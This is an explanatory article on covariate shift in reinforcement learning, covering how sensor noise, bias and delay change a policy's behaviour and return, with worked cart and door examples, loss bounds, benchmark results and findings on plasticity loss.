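# Covariate shift in reinforcement learning: how observation noise changes a policy and how the change can be detected

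## What covariate shift means for a reinforcement learning agent

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that reach a learned system while the correct output for each input stays the same. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its inputs come from sensors, which can drift, lag, drop readings and pick up noise. An agent trained on clean readings then has to act on kinds of readings that were absent from its training. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detecting such changes, that an unobserved shift can silently degrade performance. They name robotics, autonomous driving and industrial control as fields where operating conditions often differ from training conditions.

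### The loop between agent and environment

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in a state, s, which is the true condition of the world. For a walking robot, the state is the angle and speed of every joint. The agent may not have direct access to the state. It receives an observation, o, from its sensors. The rule that turns states into observations is called the observation mechanism and is written p(o|s), the probability of observation o when the state is s. Observation noise is random error in the sensor reading. It spreads the probability over several possible observations but does not change the state.

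The agent chooses an action, a, according to its policy π(a|o), which gives the probability of each action for an observation. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, with probability p(s′|s,a) and pays a reward, r. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards often count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third of its full value.

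The visitation distribution is how often each state occurs when a given policy runs in a given environment. It makes a shift in reinforcement learning different from one in, say, image classification. A classifier's images come from outside, but Mittag and colleagues stress that a policy helps generate its own future inputs, because every action alters the states that follow.

A faulty sensor therefore acts twice. It distorts the present reading, and the action that the agent takes on the distorted reading leads to states that it would otherwise have visited less often or never. One can fold the policy and the sensor into a single rule from true states to actions, the effective policy:

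π_eff(a|s) = Σₒ p(o|s) π(a|o)

The sum runs over all observations that the state can produce. If p(o|s) changes, the effective policy generally changes too, even if the policy network's weights stay the same.

### The definition from statistics

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and use, while the distribution of outputs given those inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the name comes from "covariates", a statistician's word for input features. Amos Storkey traces the term to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) also credits Shimodaira with introducing the term.

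Storkey's example is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, so P(x) changes. The risk for a person with given habits does not change, so a model that predicted it correctly before the ban still does so afterwards.

Covariate shift matters because learned models are usually right only approximately, and only where they had data. A straight line fitted to curved data will follow the curve where most of the training points lie and miss it elsewhere. Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by its importance, the ratio of the test density to the training density at that input, w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that the fit improves where the model will be used. Storkey regards the gain as mainly computational, since a simple model that has to fit only one region can replace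 a more complicated one that fits everywhere.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how much covariate shift can increase a regression model's error. Suppose the best available model is never wrong by more than ε, and no input becomes more than C times as frequent as it was in training. Even with unlimited training data, ordinary least-squares regression can select a model whose squared error is close to Cε² under the new distribution, although the best available model's would be at most ε². The selected model fits the training data equally well, but its errors are concentrated on inputs that were rare in training, and a policy network can fail in the same way.

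### Five places where a shift can start

In reinforcement learning, authors have used "distributional shift" for several different mismatches, in trajectories, in visitation distributions or in datasets. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to bring order by asking which part of the machinery changed. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

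p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

Each factor has its own generating rule, and a distributional shift occurs only if at least one of these rules changes. The first factor counts as a separate source only at the start of an episode, when the environment resets to an initial state s₀. After that, the dynamics produce the states. The table lists the five components and the change made to each in a simple test world, a 30 × 30 grid in which the agent looks for a target among obstacles.

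| Component | Factor | Change in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s₀) | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom side |
| Observation mechanism | p(o\|s) | The agent's local view slides by one cell along both axes, and cells pushed off one edge reappear at the other |
| Policy implementation | p(a\|s,o) | The software rounds the network's outputs to a fixed step size before it picks an action |
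| Transition dynamics | p(s′\|s,a) | Obstacles move by one cell per step instead of standing still |
| Reward mechanism | p(r\|s,a,s′) | The reward for the target drops from 10 to 1, the penalty for an obstacle from 10 to 1, and the cost of a move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 |

Observation noise belongs in the second row because it changes the readings that a state produces, while the state, the physics and the task stay the same.

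Policy implementation covers changes such as lower numerical precision or different hardware, which alter a network's actions without changing its parameters. Ordinary learning changes the parameters but is not a shift in this scheme. Motor noise counts as a change in dynamics, because the action here means the policy's output before the noise is added. Data that look different from step to step need not indicate a shift. For example, if obstacles have always moved one cell per step under a fixed rule, the dynamics shift only when that rule changes, such as when the obstacles start to move randomly.

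The taxonomy separates what changed from when it changed. If conditions change between training and deployment, the agent is out of distribution (OOD). If they change while the agent is interacting with the environment, the environment is non-stationary. Both can happen together. The same sensor fault can therefore affect a trained policy or one that is still learning.

Wibowo and colleagues then checked which components eleven published studies of robust or adaptive methods had varied in their experiments. Seven studies varied the initial state, seven the dynamics and one the reward (four studies varied two components). None varied the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

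This is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem. The paper uses the eleven studies as illustrations and does not claim that such tests are missing from the wider literature. It also discusses one benchmark that moves the camera and another that adds noise to observations. The result also depends partly on how the taxonomy classifies changes. One of the eleven studies changed the background colours in visual control tasks. This changes what the agent sees, but the taxonomy counts it as a change to the initial state because the colours belong to the scene and the camera works as before. The warning about claims still holds, because success with new mazes or heavier limbs does not show that a method can handle noisy sensors.

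An older and coarser division separates sensory anomalies, such as sensor faults, from semantic anomalies, such as changes in how the environment works. Mittag and colleagues cite a 2024 detection paper by Nasvytis and colleagues for this division.

### Forms of sensor change

The observation mechanism can go wrong in many ways, and they differ in what they do to the readings. Six forms recur in experiments:

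- Gaussian noise adds a fresh random error to each reading, o = s + e, where e follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- Constant bias adds the same offset every time, o = s + b, as a badly calibrated gauge does. Strictly speaking this is a systematic error rather than noise. It destroys no information, and an agent that knew b could subtract it.
- Dropped readings leave gaps, which the software typically fills with a zero or with the last value it received.
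- Delay means that the agent receives at step t a reading that belongs to step t − k. Each reading is accurate and looks perfectly ordinary; it is merely out of date. Delay does not quite fit the notation p(o|s), since the observation depends on an earlier state, unless one counts the last k states as part of the present one.
- Broken correlations leave every channel with its usual range and frequency of values, but channels that used to move together no longer do. A speed reading might bear no relation to the change in position.
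- Worst-case perturbation is the work of an adversary, or of an optimisation procedure that stands in for one. Within a set limit on its size, the procedure looks for the change to the observation that does the agent most harm. The disturbance therefore depends on the policy under attack, which is not true of a worn cable.

A test with Gaussian noise provides little information about the effects of delay. Noise widens the spread of readings, while a delay of a few steps can leave the overall frequency of each reading almost unchanged.

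### Why noise is often not pure covariate shift

Observation noise changes the agent's inputs, but the change is covariate shift only if the best action for each input stays the same. The agent's input is the observation, not the true state. Noise can change the best action for a given *observation* even though the best action for each true state stays the same.

What an observation tells the agent about the state follows from Bayes' rule:

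p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

A change in p(o|s) will usually change p(s|o) as well. Suppose a robot's position is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its sensor is exact, so a reading of 2 means position 2. If the sensor then gains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the readings rises from 1 to 1.25 and extreme readings become more common. This is the covariate part of the shift. But p(s|o) also changes. A reading of 2 now corresponds to an average position of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, because positions near the middle are more common and a high reading is often partly due to upward error. An action that suited position 2 may be wrong at 1.6.

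A smaller example isolates this second effect. A prize lies behind the left or the right door with equal chance. The agent has a sensor that indicates one of the doors, and it may open either door or wait. The door with the prize pays +1, the other door −5, and waiting pays 0. If the sensor is correct with probability q, the indicated door hides the prize with probability q, and opening it is worth

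q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−5) = 6q − 5.

With a sensor that is right 99% of the time, this comes to 0.94, and the best policy is to open the indicated door. If the sensor deteriorates until it is right only 70% of the time, opening the indicated door is worth −0.8, and the agent would do better to wait. Waiting becomes the better choice when q falls below 5/6, or about 83%. An agent with a frozen policy keeps opening doors and loses an average of 0.8 per round.

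The sensor indicates "left" with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. Half the readings are "left" both before and after the fault, so counting readings can't detect it. P(x) has stayed the same but the right response to x has changed, which is the reverse of covariate shift. A change in P(y|x) is usually called concept shift. Shimodaira's importance weights don't help either, because the ratio of new to old frequencies is exactly 1 for both readings.

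In the example, the share of "left" readings stays constant as the sensor degrades because the prize is equally likely to be behind either door. If the prize were behind the left door 80% of the time, that share would fall from 79.4% to 62% as the sensor's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, and counting enough readings would reveal the change. Most real faults change both how often each reading occurs and what it indicates. How much each change matters depends on the task. If the penalty for opening the wrong door in the original example were only 0.5, opening the indicated door would still be the best choice at 70% accuracy, and the old policy would not need to change.

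Changes in a sensor often alter P(y|x), which covariate shift assumes is fixed, because the sensor's reading does not cause the correct output. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls covariate shift the natural assumption where x causes y, as smoking habits cause disease. With a sensor, the state determines both the reading and the best action. Storkey, in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, argues more generally that if the inputs do not cause the outputs, an intervention somewhere in the process will implicitly alter P(y|x), however well the model did while conditions were stable. He therefore classes changes in measurement as "domain shift", separate from covariate shift. Calling them covariate shift is convenient in work on reinforcement learning, provided one remembers that the best action for a given reading may have changed.

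### Other uses of the term

"Covariate shift" has two further meanings, both about which states an agent visits. In imitation learning, an agent copies an expert from recorded examples. A small mistake takes it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes a larger mistake, so its errors compound. In off-policy learning, an agent evaluates or improves one policy with data logged by another, which may visit states at different frequencies. Gelada and Bellemare (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, correct for this difference by weighting each update by d_π(s)/d_μ(s), the long-run frequency of state s under the target policy π divided by its frequency under the logging policy μ. Both kinds of shift can arise with perfect sensors in an unchanged world, so Wibowo and colleagues treat mismatches that come from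 learning alone as consequences of learning and leave them out of their list of shifts.

Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, add a rarer case, in which the expert could see some fact, such as a feature of a patient, that the records omit. That fact is also more or less common in live use than in the expert's data. They prove that if the fact affects the reward but not the transitions, an imitator can end up with the worst possible policy.

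## What observation noise does to a policy that no longer learns

Engineers often freeze an agent's weights before deploying it. After that, a given observation always leads to the same action probabilities. If the sensor becomes noisy, the policy cannot adapt, and any change in the agent's behaviour comes from changes in the observations.

### From a wrong reading to an unfamiliar state

The damage builds up as a wrong reading leads to a wrong action, which leads to an unfamiliar state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings and hits a wall because the readings give the wrong position.

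A mistake does little harm if the next reading lets the agent correct it. Otherwise, the agent drifts towards states it rarely met in training. A walking robot with a good policy spends most of its training upright, so its training data contains few examples of leaning far to one side. Amortila and colleagues showed that a regression model's largest errors can occur on inputs that were rare in training. Similarly, a policy network may choose a bad action in an unfamiliar state even when the reading is accurate.

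The effect of noise depends on how readily the agent recovers from errors. Suppose an agent goes off course with probability p at each step and, once off course, returns with probability q at each step. In the long run, it spends a share p/(p + q) of its time off course. If noise raises p from 0.01 to 0.1 and q is 0.5, this share rises from 2% to 17%. If q is only 0.1 because the network performs poorly in unfamiliar states, the share rises from 9% to 50%.

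The strength of this last effect in practice is less certain, because the experiments described below measure total return, which combines the effects of all the stages. Training also offers some protection, because most algorithms try random actions that take the agent off its best course often enough for it to practise some recoveries.

### The effective policy

The effective policy, π_eff(a|s), averages the policy's action probabilities over all the readings a state can produce. Zhang and colleagues note that one can "merge" a fixed policy and a fixed disturbance of its observations into a single policy, to which the standard theory applies. A frozen policy with a noisy sensor therefore behaves exactly like some other policy with a perfect sensor, if the noise depends only on the current state.

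The expected return under noise is then

J = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d_eff(s) Σₐ π_eff(a|s) r(s,a).

Here r(s,a) is the average reward for action a in state s, and d_eff is the visitation distribution of the effective policy, with later steps given less weight. Noise changes d_eff and π_eff but not r.

Consider a cart that should stay on a line at position 0. Its policy steers right if the position reading is below 0 and left if it is above. With an exact sensor the policy is deterministic. If the sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a cart at position s steers left with probability

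π_eff(left|s) = Φ(s/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The sharp switch at 0 has become a gradual curve, and a policy without any randomness of its own now acts randomly.

Let σ be 0.5. At position 0.5 the correct action is left, and the cart steers the wrong way only if the error is more than one standard deviation downwards, which has probability 0.16. At position 0.1 a downwards error of a fifth of a standard deviation is enough, and the probability rises to 0.42. At position 2 the probability is about 3 in 100,000.

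Occasional errors soon become likely over many steps. In ten independent steps at position 0.5, the chance of at least one wrong action is 1 − 0.841¹⁰ = 0.82. (This holds the cart at 0.5 for simplicity. A moving cart has a different error probability at each position.)

How much harm these errors do depends on the surroundings. The cart errs most often close to the line, where a wrong step does little harm. But if there were a drop at position 0.6, one wrong step at 0.5 could end the episode. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much return the policy loses, and the loss can even be zero.

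### A bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on the loss with a model called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The environment follows its usual rules, but an adversary replaces each observation with whichever one harms the agent most from a permitted set B(s) around the true state, such as all readings within a distance ε. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that the model can describe natural sensor noise as well as attacks.

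The limit depends on how much the perturbation changes the policy's choice of action. The total variation distance measures this change. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Let δ be the largest such distance between the policy's action probabilities at any true state and at any permitted perturbation of it. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s with correct observations, and Ṽ(s) the expected return under the worst perturbations. The theorem states that for every state

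V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ αδ, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

The constant α depends only on the discount factor γ and R_max, the largest absolute reward in a single step, so it is the same for every policy.

One can see where the square comes from by running an undisturbed agent and a disturbed one side by side. As long as both are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most δ per step. After k actions they have separated with probability at most kδ, and from then on their rewards may differ by as much as 2R_max per step. With discounting, the total is at most

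2R_max δ(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = 2R_max δ/(1 − γ)².

The count above gives a slightly larger bound than the theorem, by about 1% at γ = 0.99, and the larger bound is safer. Suppose a single wrong action changes the reward from +1 to −1 forever. With γ = 0.5 and a small δ, the loss is about 8δ, which is within the bound from the count but exceeds the 6δ given by the theorem's printed constant. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, but the example shows that the loss can come close to the limit in a world where the agent can never recover from a mistake.

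In most worlds, the loss is much smaller than the bound. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, α is 19,802, but every policy's value lies between −100 and 100, so the loss can't exceed 200. The bound therefore adds information only if δ is below about 0.01. For a deterministic policy with a few discrete actions, such as the cart's, the distance between two action choices is either 0 or 1, so the bound becomes useless as soon as a permitted perturbation changes the action in one state.

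Zhang and colleagues describe a toy environment with three states and two actions. With correct observations, the best policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. An adversary that can show the agent any state makes it choose the wrong action every time, and the value falls to 0. Even this total loss is only about 1/200 of α.

The bound is loose partly because it uses the distance at the worst state, whereas an earlier line of the proof averages the distance over the states that the undisturbed policy visits. The bound also treats every change of action as if it were as harmful as possible, although two actions may lead to nearly the same result.

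The limit on the loss is smaller for smooth policies, whose action probabilities change little when the observation changes a little. Suppose a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and fixed standard deviation σₐ. Then the total variation distance between its action distributions at s and at a perturbed reading ŝ is at most |μ(ŝ) − μ(s)|/(2σₐ). If perturbations move the mean action half as far, the upper limit on δ halves, and so does the limit on the loss.

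A policy with a small loss can still be bad. In the toy environment, a policy that tosses a fair coin in every state has δ = 0, so it loses nothing to the adversary. But its value is only 50, half that of the best policy with correct observations.

### Returns under noise at test time

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into a training method by adding a penalty for the largest change in the policy's action that any perturbation in B(s) could cause. They then froze the policies and tested them on simulated robots, with random perturbations and with four kinds of deliberate attack. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, with and without one version of the penalty. The limit in brackets is the largest permitted error in each reading, after normalisation to a common scale.

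| Robot (error limit) | Training | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | PPO | 3168 | 2915 | 734 |
| Hopper (0.075) | PPO with penalty | 3523 | 3080 | 1403 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | PPO | 4620 | 4480 | 914 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | PPO with penalty | 4912 | 4895 | 2468 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | PPO | 5271 | 5648 | 884 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | PPO with penalty | 6624 | 6614 | 6074 |

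Random noise hardly affected the standard policies. It reduced the Hopper's return by 8% and the Walker2d's by 3%, while the Humanoid's return rose by 7%. The strongest attack, with the same limit on the size of each error, reduced returns by 77% to 83%. The penalty helped a lot against attacks, most of all for the Humanoid, but these results give little evidence that it was needed against small random errors.

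Policies with discrete actions can be even more fragile under attack. In the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, a standard agent's score fell from 21 to −21 when an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

Larger random errors can reduce a policy's return. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise grew, and faster when the noise appeared only at test time than when it was also present in training. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, also lost return under disturbance.

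This is consistent with the small losses reported in 2020, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 often produces errors larger than 0.075, the most that Zhang and colleagues allowed, and the robots were different. An error of 0.1 may also be large for a joint angle but trivial for a joint speed, so noise levels from different papers are comparable only if the papers scale their observations in the same way.

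Other researchers have tried to make policies less sensitive by rewarding regular behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) gave agents a bonus for action sequences that are easy to compress. One agent, LZ-SAC, measured compressibility with an ordinary file compression algorithm. Another, SPAC, used a neural network that learned to predict the next action from earlier ones. The researchers tested the finished policies on seven simulated control tasks with Gaussian noise at levels from 0.01 to 0.5.

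LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every noise level, and Saanum and colleagues attribute this partly to greater robustness. But LZ-SAC fell to 28% of its noise-free return and plain SAC to 30% (the paper does not link these figures to a noise level). By this measure LZ-SAC was no more robust than SAC, and its lead under noise may reflect its better performance without noise. SPAC lost a smaller share of its return than either but also started from a lower return.

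In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward the agent for making its whole trajectory of actions and internal state representations predictable. Total correlation measures how much information one saves by encoding a trajectory as a whole instead of step by step. They trained 20 agents on each of eight control tasks and tested them with Gaussian noise at five levels between 0.02 and 0.1. Their method had the best combined return under noise.

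The new method also scored higher without noise, averaging about 833 over the eight tasks against 757 for SAC, so a higher return under noise does not prove that it is more robust. Walker Stand allows a cleaner comparison because the noise-free scores were almost equal, at 983 for the new method and 985 for SAC. On this task the new method did better under observation noise, and a stronger reward for predictability made it more robust still. On Cheetah Run, however, it was no more robust to observation noise than SAC. These mixed results are encouraging but weak evidence for a general effect.

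### Why less sensitive policies lose less

Saanum and colleagues give a reason to expect observation errors to change an agent's actions less when those actions vary less with the state. In the extreme case, the agent uses no observations. The researchers let agents act normally for 15 steps, then generated the remaining actions from the earlier ones alone. On running tasks, these sequences still earned substantial reward because a steady gait is repetitive. Sensor noise after the first 15 steps could not have affected the remaining actions.

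For a policy that does use its readings, the slope of the action with respect to the observation determines the effect of a small error. If the action is a smooth function f of the observation, then

f(s + e) ≈ f(s) + f′(s)e,

and noise with standard deviation σ gives the action a standard deviation of about |f′(s)|σ. A threshold policy is flat almost everywhere, but at the threshold an arbitrarily small error can reverse the action. A policy that depends on fine detail has steep slopes or thresholds in many places, and noise wipes out the detail first.

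The cart shows the effect and its price. Replace the threshold policy with a proportional one that moves the cart by −k times the reading, so that its next position is s − k(s + e). With independent noise, its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the line settles at

σ√(k/(2 − k)).

For σ = 0.5, this is 0.50 with k = 1 and only 0.11 with k = 0.1, because the smaller k makes the policy take many small steps whose errors partly cancel. But the smaller k also makes the policy slower to correct the cart's position. With an exact sensor, if something pushes the cart away from the line, the policy with k = 1 brings it back in one step, while the policy with k = 0.1 needs seven steps to halve the distance. In a task that requires quick reactions, this slowness may hurt performance more than the noise does.

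### Independent noise, bias and delay

Errors cancel in this way only if they are independent from step to step. A constant bias repeats the same error, and a delay makes the error depend on the agent's own recent movement. The next table gives the cart's typical long-run distance from the line under each of the three disturbances. Under the threshold policy, the cart starts at 0.05 and moves 0.1 per step, so its typical distance without any disturbance is 0.05.

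| Disturbance | Threshold policy | Proportional, k = 1 | Proportional, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Constant bias of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delay of 5 steps | 0.32 | Grows without limit | 0 |

With a bias of +0.5, each policy steers the cart to where the reading is 0, which is position −0.5. With a smaller k, the cart gets to the same place more slowly. A smooth policy limits how much each action changes, as the bound requires, but this gives little protection if all the changes push in the same direction.

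For the threshold policy, no disturbance of at most 0.5 per reading does more long-run harm than a constant bias. When the cart is more than 0.5 from the line, the reading always has the correct sign, so even an adversary could not drive the cart further away. This may help explain the gap between random noise and attacks in the results of Zhang and colleagues, because an attacker can keep pushing in a harmful direction while random errors keep changing direction.

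When readings arrive five steps late, the cart under the threshold policy keeps going for five steps after crossing the line before the readings show the crossing. It then turns round and overshoots on the other side. In each full swing of 22 steps, 10 actions point the wrong way, although every reading was correct when the sensor took it. The policy with k = 1 makes such large corrections that each swing is bigger than the last. With k = 0.1, the cart approaches the line slowly enough for the old readings to remain useful, and it comes to rest there. With this delay, the cart is stable only if k is below about 0.28.

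Independent noise makes the effective policy random. Constant bias leaves it deterministic but moves the threshold from 0 to −0.5. With delay, no rule based only on the current state can describe the cart's behaviour, because two carts at the same position will steer differently if they arrived from opposite sides.

Some published tests mix these disturbances. Gu and colleagues disturbed PPO's observations on Ant, a four-legged robot, with uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so it is mostly a constant offset, and the resulting drop in return is weak evidence about the effect of random errors. They also name time delays as a cause of inaccurate observations, but their formal model excludes delays because it computes each disturbed observation from the current state alone.

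## How noise during training changes the policy that is learned

Unlike a frozen policy, an agent that keeps learning after its sensor becomes noisy can adapt to the noise. The noise changes which policy is best, because each reading gives less information about the state, and a successful learner ends up with a more cautious policy. The noise also makes learning harder, because the errors enter the estimates the agent learns from, and the agent may end up with a policy that performs badly with any sensor. Experiments usually report only the final return, which mixes these two effects, so it helps to work out first how the change in the best policy would affect the return on its own.

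### The best response to a noisy reading

Take the cart that should stay at position 0 under a proportional policy, and add a random push w with variance 1 at every step:

s′ = s + a + w, with a = −k(s + e).

The sensor error e has mean 0 and variance σ². Substituting the action gives s′ = (1 − k)s − ke + w. The three terms are independent, so the long-run variance V of the position satisfies V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ² + 1, and therefore

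V = (k²σ² + 1)/(2k − k²).

With an exact sensor, the best k is 1. The cart then cancels its whole displacement at every step, and the remaining cost of 1 comes from the latest push, which no policy can predict. Noise with σ² = 1 doubles the cost of this policy to 2. Setting the derivative of the cost with respect to k to zero gives σ²k² + k − 1 = 0, so the best k falls to 0.618 and the cost to 1.618. Retraining can't bring the cost back to 1, because the noise remains part of the effective policy. If an engineer then repairs the sensor, the retrained policy has a cost of 1.17, which is 17% higher than the original policy's cost with an exact sensor.

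| Noise variance σ² | Cost of old policy (k = 1) | Best k | Cost after retraining | Cost after retraining and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.39 | 2.56 | 1.59 |

The value 0.618 follows from Bayes' rule. Under the best policy, the position has variance 1.618 and the error has variance 1, so on average 1.618/2.618 = 62% of a reading is real displacement. The policy therefore corrects 62% of each reading.

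A constant bias of 1 also raises the old policy's mean squared distance from the line to 2. But a learner can learn to subtract the bias, which brings the mean squared distance back to 1. If someone later recalibrates the sensor and removes the bias, the subtraction becomes an error and the mean squared distance returns to 2.

Random error in the action adds to the push. Error with variance 1 also doubles the old policy's cost, but the best k is still 1, so the agent doesn't need to change its policy.

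Noise also increases the safety margin that gives the highest average reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 − m for passing an edge at a planned distance of m metres, and loses 10 if it goes over. If its position error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the best margin is 0.27 metres, which gives an average reward of 0.70. If the standard deviation doubles, keeping the old margin gives an average of −0.14, while the new best margin of 0.49 metres gives 0.44.

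### Partial observability and memory

An agent's input has the Markov property if adding information from the past would not improve the agent's prediction of what comes next. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) points out that observation noise breaks this property. The agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and generally has to maintain an estimate of the true state. Action noise preserves the property because one can average it into the transition probabilities.

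Not every sensor change makes the task partially observable. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) assumes that two different states never produce the same observation. Each observation then identifies the state, at least for an agent that knows which shift is in force, as the paper's agent does. Without this assumption, states with very different values may produce the same observation, and the task becomes partially observable. A known bias satisfies the assumption, but Gaussian noise on a continuous position violates it because any position could produce any reading. Some noise also satisfies it. For example, if positions are whole numbers and errors stay below 0.5, rounding recovers the state.

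In the cart example with noise, memory doesn't help, even though the task is partially observable. The best action cancels the whole estimated displacement, so the expected position before the next reading is always 0, whatever the earlier readings were.

Memory does help when readings are delayed. If the exact reading arrives one step late, the best proportional policy without memory has k ≈ 0.47 and a cost of 2.39. An agent that remembers its last action can add it to the old reading and correct for the sum. Only the two latest pushes then affect the state, and the cost falls to 2.

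Memory also helps if the hidden fact doesn't change. In the earlier two-door example, waiting was the best choice when the sensor was right only 70% of the time. If the prize stays behind the same door and each wait brings a new, independent reading, an agent without memory still can't earn anything, but an agent that counts readings can wait until one door has three more in its favor than the other. This takes about six readings on average. The odds that this door hides the prize are then (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and opening it has an expected reward of 0.56.

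### How noise disrupts learning

Noise during training can harm a policy much more than added caution would. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained policies on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with different levels of noise, for a million steps. They used PPO and RAP, which trains the agent against a population of adversaries that try to destabilise it. Policies trained without noise coped well with random observation noise at test time, but adding observation noise during training made the return drop suddenly to nearly zero. Bordne and Biedenkapp read the results as showing a loss at every level of test noise. If the noise had only made the policies more cautious, they would have lost a little with a clean sensor and gained with a noisy one.

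A collapse this large points to failed learning rather than caution. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agent can't learn the behaviour of the cart and the noise at the same time. They tested longer training only for noise in the physics, where up to two million steps did not close the gap. For observation noise, too little training remains a possible explanation.

One way in which noise can harm learning lies in the value estimates. Many algorithms learn by temporal-difference (TD) updates. They move the estimated value of the current observation and action, Q(o,a), towards a target built from the reward and the network's own estimate for the next step:

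target = r + γQ(o′,a′).

Observation noise corrupts both o and o′. Suppose an agent chooses between path A, which always ends in a reward of 1, and path B, which always ends in a reward of 0. It sees the choice clearly, but halfway along each path it gets a reading of which path it is on, and that reading is correct only 70% of the time. If it takes both paths equally often, it learns a value of 0.7 for the reading "A" and 0.3 for the reading "B". With no discounting, the average target is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for choosing path A and 0.42 for choosing path B.

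The true gap of 1 has shrunk to 0.16. A second noisy reading along the way would shrink it to less than 0.03, which other errors could easily hide. An agent that learned from complete returns would learn the correct values of 1 and 0, because it would not use the readings in between. A policy trained on clean readings also avoids the problem, since its training ends before the noise starts. This is one reason noise in training could do more damage than the same noise at test time.

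TD updates can also become unstable, because the estimates feed back into their own targets. Suppose errors make each target 2% too high and rewards are negligible. With γ = 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01, so they double about every 70 rounds.

### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Networks in reinforcement learning tend to lose it, partly because they overfit to their first experiences, which were collected while the policy was still poor. Bordne and Biedenkapp suspected that noise worsens this loss. Errors with mean 0 should average out over training if every sample has the same influence, but a network that overfits to its early samples also fits their errors.

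The researchers trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robot tasks (walker-run, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk) and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.05 to the observations. They tested SAC alone and with two remedies, applied separately and together. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network. Periodic resets give the networks new random weights every 200,000 steps, and the networks then relearn from stored experience.

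To measure plasticity, they took the network's current predictions, shifted each by a random amount between −1 and 1, and trained the network briefly on the shifted values. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes:

P = (L_before − L_after)/L_before.

A network with P = 1 can fit the new values completely, and one with P = 0 has made no progress.

Mild observation noise strongly impaired plain SAC on the quadruped and the humanoid, whereas action noise made a noticeable difference only at higher levels. Bordne and Biedenkapp say this confirms that noise in training does far more harm than the same noise at test time. Their results support the claim that noisy training is harmful, but they report no results for policies trained without noise and tested with it. The evidence for the comparison therefore still comes from the cart-pole results of Glossop and colleagues.

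The link between noise and plasticity depended on the task. On quadruped-run, most runs that did no better than random actions had lost nearly all plasticity, and this group grew as noise increased. The trend was weaker on humanoid-walk, where many agents failed under high noise despite losing only a little plasticity. On walker-run, the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise in this task keeps the agent from settling too early on a simple behaviour.

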